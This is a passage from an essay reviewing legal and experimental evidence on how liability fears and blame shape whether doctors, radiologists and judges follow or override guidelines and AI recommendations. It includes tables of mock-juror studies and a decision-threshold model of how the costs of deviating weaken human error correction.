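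These figures omit the lawsuits that nobody brought, so they don't show that guidelines do doctors more harm than good. When a doctor has followed a guideline, an attorney may see little chance of winning and turn the patient away. Of the patients' attorneys in the survey, 26% said that a guideline had led them to decline a case at least once in the past year, and 31% said that one had influenced them to bring a case. Following a guideline may protect a doctor most by keeping lawyers from ever contacting her, and insurers have no files on those cases. The study therefore cannot show how much safer it is for a doctor to follow a guideline. That would require knowing how many injured patients had doctors who followed one and how many had doctors who did not.

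### Defensive decisions

A decision is defensive when someone chooses an option because it is easier to defend than the one they think is best. In medicine, this usually means ordering tests or procedures mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. The chest-pain doctor is deciding defensively if she believes the man should go home but admits him because a chart full of normal test results would look better in court.

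Compliance bias is defensive decision-making in which following the recommendation happens to be easier to defend. If the tool had recommended discharge, the same fear might have led her to override it and admit the man.

Researchers struggle to measure how common defensive medicine is. Mello cites an estimate that it costs the United States nearly $7 billion a year, and Mackey and Liang cite one of $55.6 billion for 2008 that also includes the other costs of malpractice. Neither can be very precise, because the same scan may protect the doctor, earn her a fee and reassure her patient. Asking doctors about their motives doesn't solve the problem, because a doctor may not know which motive led her to order the scan, and one who wants malpractice reform has a reason to emphasize her fear of lawsuits.

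*Key Factors that Promote Low-Value Care* reports interviews with experts from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. Most thought that many clinicians provide extra care because they fear lawsuits or complaints. Several Dutch experts thought their country might have less defensive medicine because lawsuits are less frequent there. But the experts also said that clinicians fear making a mistake and disappointing patients, so some of this behavior would probably continue even if nobody could sue.

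Surveys of managers are further limited because outsiders seldom know which option was best for the firm. Aschauer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing managers who would have to justify a bad forecast with managers who could get out of justifying it.

### Maine's safe harbor

If fear of lawsuits causes unnecessary care, doctors should provide less of it once they know that following a guideline will protect them. Maine offered this protection, known as a safe harbor, through a project in the 1990s. The state adopted 20 guidelines in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. Doctors who joined the project could defeat a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed the relevant guideline. Patients could not use the guidelines against any doctor, but they could argue that a guideline did not apply or that the doctor had not followed it.

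The project had little visible effect. Mello describes a study that found no significant fall in caesarean sections attributable to the project, and few surveyed doctors thought it had changed defensive medicine or their risk of being sued. By late 1997, published studies had identified only one case in which a doctor used the defense. *GAO's Maine Practice Guidelines (1995)*, a review for Congress, was inconclusive on whether defensive medicine had declined, partly because the state's major insurer kept its records in six incompatible systems.

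This is some evidence against the idea that liability controls what doctors do, but the test was weak. By one estimate, the guidelines covered only 3–4% of medical practice in the state. Doctors may also have doubted that the defense would work, since hardly anyone had tried it in court.

A wider safe harbor might not have helped them much either. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety (2014)* examined closed claims in Oregon to estimate such a law's effect there. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, the law would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of claims.

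### When doctors conform

Doctors often do not follow guidelines. Mello concludes that most guidelines do not appear to describe what doctors actually do. One reason is their number, which a 1994 review put at more than 1,600. They vary in quality and sometimes contradict one another. Some come from insurers trying to save money, and others require equipment that a rural hospital does not have. Many are also deliberately loose. A guideline on depression has to leave more to a doctor's judgment than one on anesthesia, where much the same procedure suits most patients.

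Non-adherence is less puzzling if doctors are protecting themselves by doing what their colleagues do. When most of the profession ignores a guideline, a doctor who ignores it too is following custom, which most courts look to. Norm theory would also predict that she feels little extra regret, because doctors do not normally follow the guideline.

Conformity is likely to be stronger where a guideline is clear, widely accepted and hard to dismiss as inapplicable. David Eddy, a founder of the guideline movement, proposed separate names for recommendations of different strength. A "standard" rests on solid evidence and near-unanimous agreement among patients that the results are desirable. Eddy thought that departing from a standard should raise suspicion of malpractice, but that departing from a "guideline" should not do so by itself. An "option" leaves the doctor free to choose.

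Doctors also have more reason to follow guidelines when someone checks their compliance before anything has gone wrong. Health insurers can refuse to pay for care outside their guidelines. A malpractice insurer in Utah and another in Colorado made compliance with their obstetric guidelines a condition of coverage, so a doctor who didn't follow them risked losing her insurance even if every patient did well.

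A guideline's effect also depends on what it recommends. A nervous doctor has two reasons to order a test that a guideline recommends, since the test is also the cautious choice. But when the guideline recommends restraint, the doctor has to choose between following it and being cautious. Hall mentions a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised restraint in using a blood test for prostate cancer. A doctor who hears about that verdict may conclude that ordering the test is safer, whatever the guidelines recommend.

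### Miscalculated sentences

When a professional follows a guideline, it is hard to know whether the guideline made any difference, because they might have made the same decision without it. Sentencing guidelines offered researchers a way around this problem. Court staff enter details of the offense and the offender's record on a worksheet and calculate a recommended sentence. Where the guidelines are advisory, the judge can depart from that recommendation. A harsh sentence that matches a harsh recommendation may only mean that the judge and the people who wrote the guidelines view the crime similarly.

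Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used calculation errors on these worksheets to test whether the recommendations affect sentences. Suppose two similar offenders should each have a recommendation of two years, but an error puts three on one worksheet. The error reveals nothing about the offender and doesn't reflect anyone's view of the crime, so if the offender with the mistaken recommendation tends to get a longer sentence, the recommendation itself must have had an effect. Bushway and colleagues found that mistaken recommendations affected sentences.

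Judges who did not notice the slip may simply have trusted the figure, without being afraid of anything. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, could also produce the result. A literature review by the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes an argument that anchoring is the main reason the average federal sentence hardly changed in length after the guidelines became advisory. If judges had been following the guidelines mainly because they had to, sentences should have moved further once judges could depart more freely. But the old sentences had become customary by then, and judges might have hesitated to depart from them for that reason.

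### Two predictions about algorithms

In 2019, two groups of legal scholars drew different lessons from malpractice law for doctors who use AI. As Tacconelli and colleagues summarize the first argument, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that the law favors standard care, so a doctor takes a legal risk if she accepts an AI's advice to do something unusual. On this view, following the AI is legally safe when it recommends standard care, but overriding it is safer when it recommends another treatment, even if that treatment would be better for the patient.

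Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worried about the opposite problem, which they called "tort-induced over-reliance on machine learning". Once AI systems outperform physicians, a doctor who overrides one and turns out to be wrong will struggle to show that she was careful. Fear of liability could push doctors to follow the system even when they have good reason not to.

The two predictions mostly concern different times, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tobia and colleagues cite both groups for the idea that the law may come to favor following AI as its use spreads. If most doctors in a specialty start to follow a tool, following it becomes the custom. A medical society could speed this up by recommending the tool in a guideline. A court could also act before the profession does, as in *Helling*, if it decided that consulting the tool was an inexpensive and obvious precaution.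 So far, potential jurors' and physicians' ratings of the chemotherapy decisions only partly support each prediction.

Overriding an algorithm could also be harder to defend than departing from a guideline. A guideline covers a whole class of patients, so a doctor can often argue that hers was an exception. The chest-pain tool based its advice on this man's own age, history and blood test. His doctor can still point to something the tool did not take into account, such as the pain when she pressed his ribs, but she can't dismiss the recommendation as general advice.

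A patient's lawyer can also find a rejected recommendation more easily than a guideline, because the recommendation is already in the chart. To use a guideline, the lawyer has to find it and persuade the court that it applied, which may partly explain why guidelines appeared in under 7% of the claims that Hyams and colleagues reviewed.

A tool's opacity could help either side in a malpractice case. Guideline panels usually publish their evidence, so an expert can explain to a jury why a doctor should or should not have followed a guideline. If nobody can explain why a tool recommended admission, the doctor has a better excuse for overriding it. But if she follows the recommendation and it turns out to be wrong, she will struggle to show that she had a good reason to trust it.

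A California court considered a related excuse in *Wickline*, a case that Mello describes. The state's health insurance program had refused to pay for a longer hospital stay after surgery, the doctors discharged the patient, and she later lost her leg. Although the doctors were not defendants, the court warned that a physician who accepts such a refusal against their medical judgment cannot use the insurer "as the liability scapegoat". By the same reasoning, a doctor who discharged the man with chest pain because an algorithm recommended it, despite thinking he should stay in hospital, could not expect to shift the blame to the algorithm.

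## Whether other people blame overriding more than following

In American malpractice trials, jurors usually decide whether a doctor was careful enough, and patients and voters form their own opinions without legal training. Researchers have tested such reactions with invented cases in which a professional follows or overrides a recommendation and, usually, someone is harmed. People judged overriding more harshly than following in most of the medical experiments, but not in the main experiment about a judge.

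### The same dose with and without the AI's support

Tobia and colleagues ran the original chemotherapy experiment in March 2020, using a story from Price, Gerke and Cohen's article. In the story, an AI advises a physician to give a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Each of the 1,356 American adults in the analysis read one of the four versions of the story and rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

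Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also ran it in 2023 and 2024 with 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals. They chose Germany because its courts rely mainly on independent medical experts, whereas American juries must choose between experts hired by each side. The laypeople imagined serving as jurors, and the physicians imagined serving as medical experts. The researchers told both groups that the treatment had caused the harm, so participants only had to judge whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

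The table gives the average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI overridden | Nonstandard dose, AI followed | Nonstandard dose, AI overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

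The published article gives the third figure for German physicians as 60.07, which is evidently a misprint because the scale has only seven points. The reported differences between the groups imply a figure of about 6.07.

In the American averages, following the AI and giving the standard dose each raised a physician's rating, and the two effects add together. Following the AI raised it by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 and 0.29. A physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose lost both gains, so in 2023 her rating fell by 0.71 points. One who rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose lost the gain from following the AI but received the gain from giving the standard dose, so her rating fell by only 0.13.

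This helps explain why all three groups clearly penalized rejecting standard advice but did not clearly distinguish between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points among Americans, 0.72 among German physicians and 0.51 among German adults.

Tacconelli and colleagues also tested whether accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were equivalent, meaning that any difference was too small to matter. The two were equivalent in all three groups, but the researchers had set a generous limit of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American adults. The German adults' penalty of 0.51 points for rejecting standard advice would have passed the same test. In 2020, people rated rejecting nonstandard advice 0.54 points below accepting it, a statistically clear difference that still counted as equivalent. Rejecting nonstandard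 advice may therefore still carry a modest penalty.

The German results are less consistent. For the same dose, German physicians rated a physician who overrode the algorithm 0.76 points lower than one who followed it when the dose was nonstandard, and 0.24 points lower when it was standard. For German adults, the differences were 0.07 and 0.30. Only the 0.76 and 0.30 differences are statistically clear, though all eight comparisons in the table show lower ratings for overriding. German physicians were also more lenient overall, giving even the lowest-rated decision an average of 5.31 out of 7, so a lower rating can still fall far short of a finding of negligence.

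The American penalty for overriding shrank by about two thirds between the two experiments. Tobia and colleagues had expected it to grow as AI became more common, because people's ideas of what is reasonable seem to depend partly on what they think most physicians do. But the fall may not reflect a real change of opinion, because the two teams recruited through different survey companies, and the second excluded nearly half of its American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

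### A penalty for overriding or protection for following

People may judge a doctor who overrides an AI more harshly than if she had never used one, or they may judge a doctor who follows it less harshly. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool would want to know which. The chemotherapy experiments can't show this because every physician in them had an AI's advice.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a comparison without AI in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In the experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). Participants answered the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by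 artificial intelligence*). Answering no meant siding with the patient or family suing the radiologist.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality too, and misses one in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
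| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged radiologists who had all missed an abnormality. When participants knew nothing about error rates, they were harsher on a radiologist who had overridden a correct AI alarm than on one who had used no AI. They were not clearly more lenient toward a radiologist who had followed an AI that also missed the abnormality than toward one without AI.

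*Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006) found the reverse with an older kind of computer aid. In one experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. They blamed the doctor less if he had agreed with the aid, or followed it against his own opinion, than if he had used no aid. If he had overridden the aid, they blamed him about as much as if he had used none.

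*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* found that people punished a selfish choice less if it followed selfish advice, and more if it went against generous advice, than if there had been no advice. Participants chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or an AI recommending one of the two options. Another 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each choice. On average, they spent 4.3 points punishing a selfish choice that followed selfish advice, 5.4 when there had been no advice, and 6.1 when the chooser had rejected advice to be generous.

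They even spent about half a point more on punishing a generous choice if it went against advice. The advice did not warn of a hidden danger, so this small effect suggests that people can be punished simply for rejecting advice. None of these punishments depended on whether the adviser was an AI or a person, so the asymmetry may not be specific to algorithms. A doctor who rejected a colleague's advice might face much the same reaction.

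A tool's reliability also matters. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This fits the brain-bleed case, where the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% after participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. The share fell much less in the cancer case.

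But disclosure also helped radiologists whose AI had missed the abnormality. A 1% miss rate may have suggested that the case was hard, since even a very accurate system got it wrong. As a result, the gap between overriding and following persisted. It narrowed from 22.9 to 14.8 percentage points for the brain bleed, while for lung cancer it was 15.2 points without the error rates and 16.7 with them. The radiologist's routine can matter too. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which reading the scan twice reduced the share finding fault from nearly 75% to 53%.

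### Overriding to be more cautious

Every radiologist in Bernstein and colleagues' stories missed a disease. None followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through needless treatment, or overrode an all-clear and reported something that was not there. Participants may therefore have been reacting to an ignored warning, and might have felt differently about a radiologist who overrode the AI to be on the safe side.

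In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher studied disagreement in both directions. They asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. The radiologist either saw a low risk and recommended another scan in six months, or saw a medium risk and recommended more imaging immediately. Participants rated their agreement with the recommendation from 1 to 6.

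| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Average agreement with the radiologist | Would follow the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | No AI | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Wait six months | More imaging now | 4.01 | 47.9% |
| More imaging now | Wait six months | 4.63 | 64.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because the radiologist gives the same advice in both. When the radiologist contradicted an AI recommendation for more imaging, participants' agreement fell by about half a point and they were less willing to wait. They also rated the radiologist lower and were less likely to recommend a similar one to family and friends. Participants showed no such loss of confidence in a radiologist who recommended more imaging than the AI did.

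That last result is harder to interpret because no group read about a radiologist and an AI who both recommended immediate imaging. Participants may have welcomed the extra test enough to overlook the disagreement. About 40% of them preferred to take action and do everything possible in medical situations generally, while 19% preferred to wait or do only what was necessary. Those who preferred action were especially favorable to a radiologist who wanted more imaging than the AI, and those who preferred less care were less favorable. But when the radiologist wanted less imaging than the AI, people who preferred less care were not significantly more favorable than those with middling preferences.

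Nobody in these stories was injured, so the ratings measure confidence rather than blame. They show that people can think less of a professional for overriding an algorithm even before anyone knows which was right. If patients with chest pain react similarly, a doctor who overrides a tool would lose more of their confidence by sending them home than by admitting them.

### Blame for giving up one's own judgment

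People may also blame a professional for following an algorithm if they think she should have decided for herself. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports some evidence of this from experiments. In 2021, more than 2,700 Americans read about a judge who gave probation instead of prison to a man with more than one drunk-driving conviction. The man later killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash.

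In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm recommends probation and the judge follows it, or it recommends prison and the judge overrides it. The decision and the death are the same in every version, so the comparison is close to ideal. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

Participants blamed a judge who had the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale if the judge followed the advice and by 6% if the judge overrode it. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically clear. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. Advice from an experienced probation officer had similar effects. All of these effects were small and did not change whether people would vote for the judge.

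Ozer and colleagues repeated the main comparisons in March 2022 with another 1,423 Americans. This time, blame did not clearly differ between judges who followed the algorithm, overrode it, or decided alone. These results are evidence against the idea that judges can avoid blame by following an algorithm, and they don't show that overriding one brings extra blame.

The 2022 participants were more likely to think the judge should have relied less on the algorithm when the judge had followed it, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. One participant wrote that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that the belief that the judge should have relied less on the algorithm accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for following it.

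That is two thirds of a very small effect, amounting to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. People may also have blamed the judge first and decided afterwards that the judge should have thought more independently. The researchers caution that the estimate is not very robust.

Pezzo's results suggest that people do not always object when a professional defers to a computer. Participants found less fault with a doctor who followed a computer aid against his own opinion than with a doctor who had no aid.

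One possible reason is that the two decisions differ in kind. Ozer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public wants experts to help carry out decisions, not make them. Whether a patient has a disease is a question of fact, which a computer might answer more accurately. Whether to release a repeat drunk driver also depends on how much risk the public should bear, and people may expect a judge to decide that personally. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

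### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments measured different things. The chemotherapy researchers asked whether a decision was reasonable, Bernstein and colleagues asked whether the radiologist had met a duty, and Ozer and colleagues asked about blame. A correct warning from an algorithm is evidence of what a careful professional could have noticed, so it might affect judgments of care more than feelings of blame.

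An older mock trial suggests the opposite. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent potential jurors a DVD of a trial about suspected appendicitis. The physician's use of a diagnostic aid did not affect whether jurors thought he had met the standard of care. But jurors who found him liable wanted a harsher punishment if he had overridden the aid than if he had followed it.

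The verdicts in that trial are somewhat doubtful because an earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), reports a different result. In the abstract, the 655 mock jurors were more likely to find against a physician who ignored an aid's indication that appendicitis was probable. The punishment result is the same in both versions, although only the 249 jurors who found the physician liable rated punishment. People evidently can react to an override when deciding how harshly to treat someone, so the choice to measure blame cannot by itself explain why Ozer and colleagues found no penalty.

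Custom does not explain it either, since Americans penalized overriding equally at both chemotherapy doses. Ozer and colleagues' participants may have thought that judges normally imprison repeat drunk drivers, but this belief would raise blame in every version of the story because the judge always makes the same decision. It would hide a difference between following and overriding only if nearly everyone already gave the judge the maximum blame on the scale.

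The algorithm turning out to be right cannot explain why people penalized the radiologist and the cancer physician for overriding it, but not the judge. It was right in all three cases when harm followed an override. Madanay and colleagues also found that confidence fell when nobody knew who was right.

Whether the professional could have checked the warning may matter more. When an AI correctly flags a brain bleed, the radiologist can look at the scan again and find it, but a judge can't confirm a prediction of a car crash next year by rereading the case file. People may therefore see overriding a correct diagnosis as carelessness and overriding a correct prediction as bad luck. This would suggest that the chest-pain doctor is more open to blame if her patient was already having a heart attack than if he has one three weeks later. That is only a guess, since no experiment here varied whether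 the warning could be checked.

None of the experiments put a doctor and a judge in comparable situations, so it is hard to tell how much profession matters. The penalty for rejecting advice is not limited to medicine, because people who divided money with a charity had no professional role and others still punished them for rejecting advice. A single story about one drunk driver cannot establish that judges in general escape the penalty, and Ozer and colleagues did not test how people react when a judge jails someone unnecessarily.

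Trust in experts has more direct support, because Ozer and colleagues measured it in their 2022 experiment. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed it, the high-trust participants blamed the judge about 17% less, although in a simpler analysis that relationship was weak enough to be chance. Most participants did not trust experts enough to blame the overriding judge more than one who had decided alone. A small average difference could therefore hide a real penalty that only people who trust experts impose.

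If people trust medical AI more than software that predicts crime, that could explain much of the difference between doctors and judges. Bernstein and colleagues' brain-bleed results fit this explanation, since participants were much more forgiving of an override when they knew that half of the AI's alarms were false. But Ozer and colleagues did not assign trust at random, and people who trust experts may differ in other ways that affect blame. Together, trust in the advice and the expectation that a judge should decide personally explain the mixed results better than the measure or custom does.

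The table compares the main results. A difference is "unclear" if it could easily be due to chance.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues | US adults judge physicians who gave the same harmful dose after overriding or following an AI | Overriding rated 1.22 points less reasonable out of 7, at both doses |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults | Same | Overriding rated 0.42 points lower at both doses |
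| Tacconelli and colleagues, German adults | Same | 0.30 points lower at the standard dose; 0.07 at the nonstandard dose (unclear) |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German physicians | Same | 0.24 points lower at the standard dose (unclear); 0.76 at the nonstandard dose |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Radiologist misses an abnormality that the AI found, or that it also missed | Share siding with the patient: 72.9% against 50.0% for a brain bleed, 78.7% against 63.5% for lung cancer |
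| Arkes and colleagues | Physician overrides or follows a diagnostic aid | No effect of the aid on verdicts; harsher punishment for overriding among jurors who found him liable |
| Pezzo | Doctor errs after overriding a computer aid, following it or using none | Less fault for following; overriding about the same as using no aid |
| *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* | Selfish choice against or in line with advice | More punishment for rejecting advice (6.1 against 4.3 points), whether from an AI or a person |
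| Madanay and colleagues | Radiologist recommends waiting, against or in line with the AI; no harm occurs | Agreement with the radiologist 4.01 against 4.55 out of 6; no loss for recommending more imaging than the AI |
| Ozer and colleagues, 2021 | Judge grants probation after overriding or following an algorithm, or alone | Blame 6% of the scale higher for overriding and 9% higher for following than for deciding alone; difference between the two unclear |
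| Ozer and colleagues, 2022 | Same | All differences unclear |

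## How the cost of deviating weakens human error correction

A doctor who expects extra regret, blame or paperwork after a failed override has a reason to follow advice she believes is wrong. Hospitals and courts keep a person in charge partly so that someone can reject bad advice, and these expectations make that less likely. The harm depends on how good her overrides would have been.

### A lower threshold for admission

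McLaughlin and Spiess add the cost of deviating to the decision to admit a patient. As before, a needless admission costs *c*₁ and discharging an ill patient costs *c*₂, so the doctor should admit anyone whose risk is above *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). Now suppose the tool recommends admission. If she sends the patient home and he has a heart attack, she bears a further personal cost, *D*. She therefore admits anyone whose risk is above the lower threshold of *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *D*).

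Let *c*₁ be 1, *c*₂ be 3 and *D* be 2. Most hospitals would regard a missed heart attack as far worse than this, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The threshold falls from 25% to 16.7%. Suppose the doctor has examined the man with chest pain, taken the tool's advice into account and put his risk at 20%. Discharging him has an expected cost of 0.6 and admitting him 0.8, so she thinks he should go home. But including *D* raises her own expected cost of discharging him to 1.0, so she admits him.

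Her estimate of 20% already includes whatever she learned from the recommendation. The threshold has moved only because she would now face worse consequences for an error, and the change does not benefit the patient.

The distortion can also work in the opposite direction. McLaughlin and Spiess show that feeling losses more keenly than gains would make both kinds of error more costly when they result from going against the advice. If losses weigh 5/3 as much as gains, *D* is 2 and the extra cost of a needless admission is 2/3. The doctor's threshold for admission then rises to 35.7% when the tool recommends discharge. She would discharge a patient whose risk she puts at 30% if the tool recommended discharge, but admit the same patient if it recommended admission.

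Institutions may penalize only one of these errors, because a needless test or detention rarely causes an outcry. The next example therefore adds a penalty only for discharging an ill patient against the algorithm's advice.

Overriding can bring penalties that do not depend on the outcome, such as having to write a justification or argue with a supervisor. If every override carries a penalty of *d* for the doctor, her threshold after advice to admit is (*c*₁ − *d*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). The threshold falls to 12.5% when *d* is 0.5. When *d* is 1 or more, it reaches zero, and she would admit even a patient she knew to be well. A penalty for errors alone cannot have this effect, because a doctor who is certain she is right expects no penalty. Routine obstacles may therefore deter people from overriding even when they are surest they are right.

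### How much harm the extra cost does

McLaughlin and Spiess work through an example in which the person and the algorithm each have half of the relevant information. In the chest pain case, the doctor has a signal *H* and the tool has a signal *M*. The signals are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill whenever they add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends admission when *M* is above one half.

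Without the tool, the doctor's best estimate of the risk is *H*. With a loss of 3 for discharging an ill patient and 1 for admitting a well one, she discharges the quarter of patients for whom *H* is 0.25 or less. Some of them are ill (3.1% of all patients), which adds 0.094 to her expected loss per patient. She admits everyone else, including many who are well (28.1% of all patients), which adds 0.281. Her total expected loss is 0.375.

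The tool halves this loss. When it recommends admission, a patient with a low *H* is twice as likely to be ill as she would have thought without it, so she discharges him only if *H* is 1/8 or less. An extra cost of 2 lowers that cut-off to 1/12. The table follows from these cut-offs.

| | Wrong advice to admit that she overrides | Correct advice to admit that she overrides | Overrides of advice to admit that prove right | Expected loss per patient |
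|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | – | 0.375 |
| Tool, no extra cost | 43.8% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 0.1875 |
| Tool, *D* = 2 | 30.6% | 0.9% | 91.7% | 0.191 |
| Tool, *D* without limit | 0% | 0% | – | 0.219 |

With an extra cost of 2, the doctor catches about 30% fewer of the tool's mistaken admissions, yet the expected loss hardly changes because she gives up the overrides she was least sure of. Among 48,000 patients, she admits about 1,000 whom she would otherwise have sent home. Of these, 792 are well and 208 are ill. The needless admissions add 792 to the total loss and the heart attacks she no longer misses subtract 624, for a net increase of 168, or 0.0035 per patient.

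In this example, the harm grows with the square of the change in the doctor's cut-off, so a strong reluctance to override is disproportionately more harmful than a mild one. But a doctor who never overrode advice to admit would lose only a sixth of the tool's benefit, because the tool is good and she could still override advice to discharge.

The table also shows why a hospital should be careful about judging oversight by the accuracy of overrides, which rises from 87.5% to 91.7% even as decisions get worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that as the extra cost of deviating grows, people follow the advice at least as often as before, and mistaken overrides eventually disappear because people override only when they are certain. If a department has few overrides and nearly all of them are correct, its tool may be excellent, or its doctors may be afraid to override it.

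### When advice is worse than no advice

A reluctant doctor does more harm when cases are uncertain. In a second example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the two signals do not settle whether the patient is ill. His risk is the average of *H* and *M*, and either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1. The tool reports its estimate of the risk, and the doctor reads anything above 50% as advice to admit. Her expected loss is 0.375 if she decides alone and 0.333 if she makes the best use of the tool.

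Now suppose that any error she makes by going against the advice, in either direction, adds an extra 2 to her loss. She will override advice to admit only if she puts the risk at 25% or less, and advice to discharge only if she puts it above 75%. Once she has taken the tool's estimate into account, no patient meets either condition, so she follows every recommendation and her expected loss returns to 0.375. The tool no longer provides any benefit, because it is exactly as good alone as she is alone and she adds nothing to it.

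A worse tool would leave her patients worse off than if she had none. If it made recommendations at random, she would still follow all of them, since her own estimates are always between 25% and 75%. Her expected loss would be 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Without the extra cost of deviating, she would ignore the random tool and her expected loss would stay at 0.375.

This is why McLaughlin and Spiess can prove that advice is sometimes worse than none. A doctor who understands a recommendation and bears no extra cost for rejecting it cannot do worse on average by seeing it, because she can ignore it. If the extra cost is high, she may follow a tool that is less informative than her own judgment. With the extra cost in the second example, any such tool would do harm. But with a smaller extra cost or a better tool, advice can leave patients better off, so the result gives no reason to expect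 harm from advice in general.

The model also assumes that the doctor and the hospital agree on how bad each mistake is. If she was already too willing to discharge patients, pushing her towards the tool's advice could improve her decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge this, and it matters for the evidence on judges below.

People with algorithmic advice often do worse than the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles, in only 16 of which people assisted by an algorithm outperformed both unassisted people and the algorithm. Participants in the paper's own hiring experiment did outperform both, using an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. The review's results could come from people overriding good advice as well as from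 following bad advice, so they do not establish that people override too little.

### Errors caught and correct advice spoiled

For a yes-or-no decision, an overseer's value is the number of errors she corrects minus the number she introduces. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who overrides 60% of its errors and 4% of its correct recommendations corrects 60 errors and introduces 36, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92.4%.

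If the same overseer becomes reluctant and overrides only 20% of the errors and 1% of the correct recommendations, she corrects 20 errors and introduces nine, for an accuracy of 91.1%. A larger share of her overrides are right (69%, up from 62.5%), and she still improves on the algorithm, but by less than half as much as before.

The more accurate an algorithm is, the more selective its overseer must be to do more good than harm. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, she must override its errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides its correct recommendations. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99 to one. These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad, but an overseer who catches a few fatal errors could be worth having even if she spoils many minor decisions.

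*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives some idea of how well real clinicians judge when to reject an AI's diagnosis. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these and were right to do so in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Otology professors rejected the AI more often than residents did, but were right in only 11 of 26 such cases.

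Those clinicians would probably have gained little from resisting the AI more often. They deferred to a wrong AI diagnosis in only 16 cases, but settled on a wrong diagnosis in 71 cases where they did not defer. The AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71, since there were more than two possible diagnoses. After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The AI's diagnosis was also correct in 33 of those 46 cases, so deference cannot explain why clinicians abandoned most of them.

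### Physicians who followed wrong labels

An overseer corrects an algorithm's error only if she notices it and is willing to risk overriding the algorithm. If she notices 60% of the errors but dares to override only a third of those, she corrects 20%. Two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) suggest that physicians may often fail to notice errors, even with the evidence in front of them.

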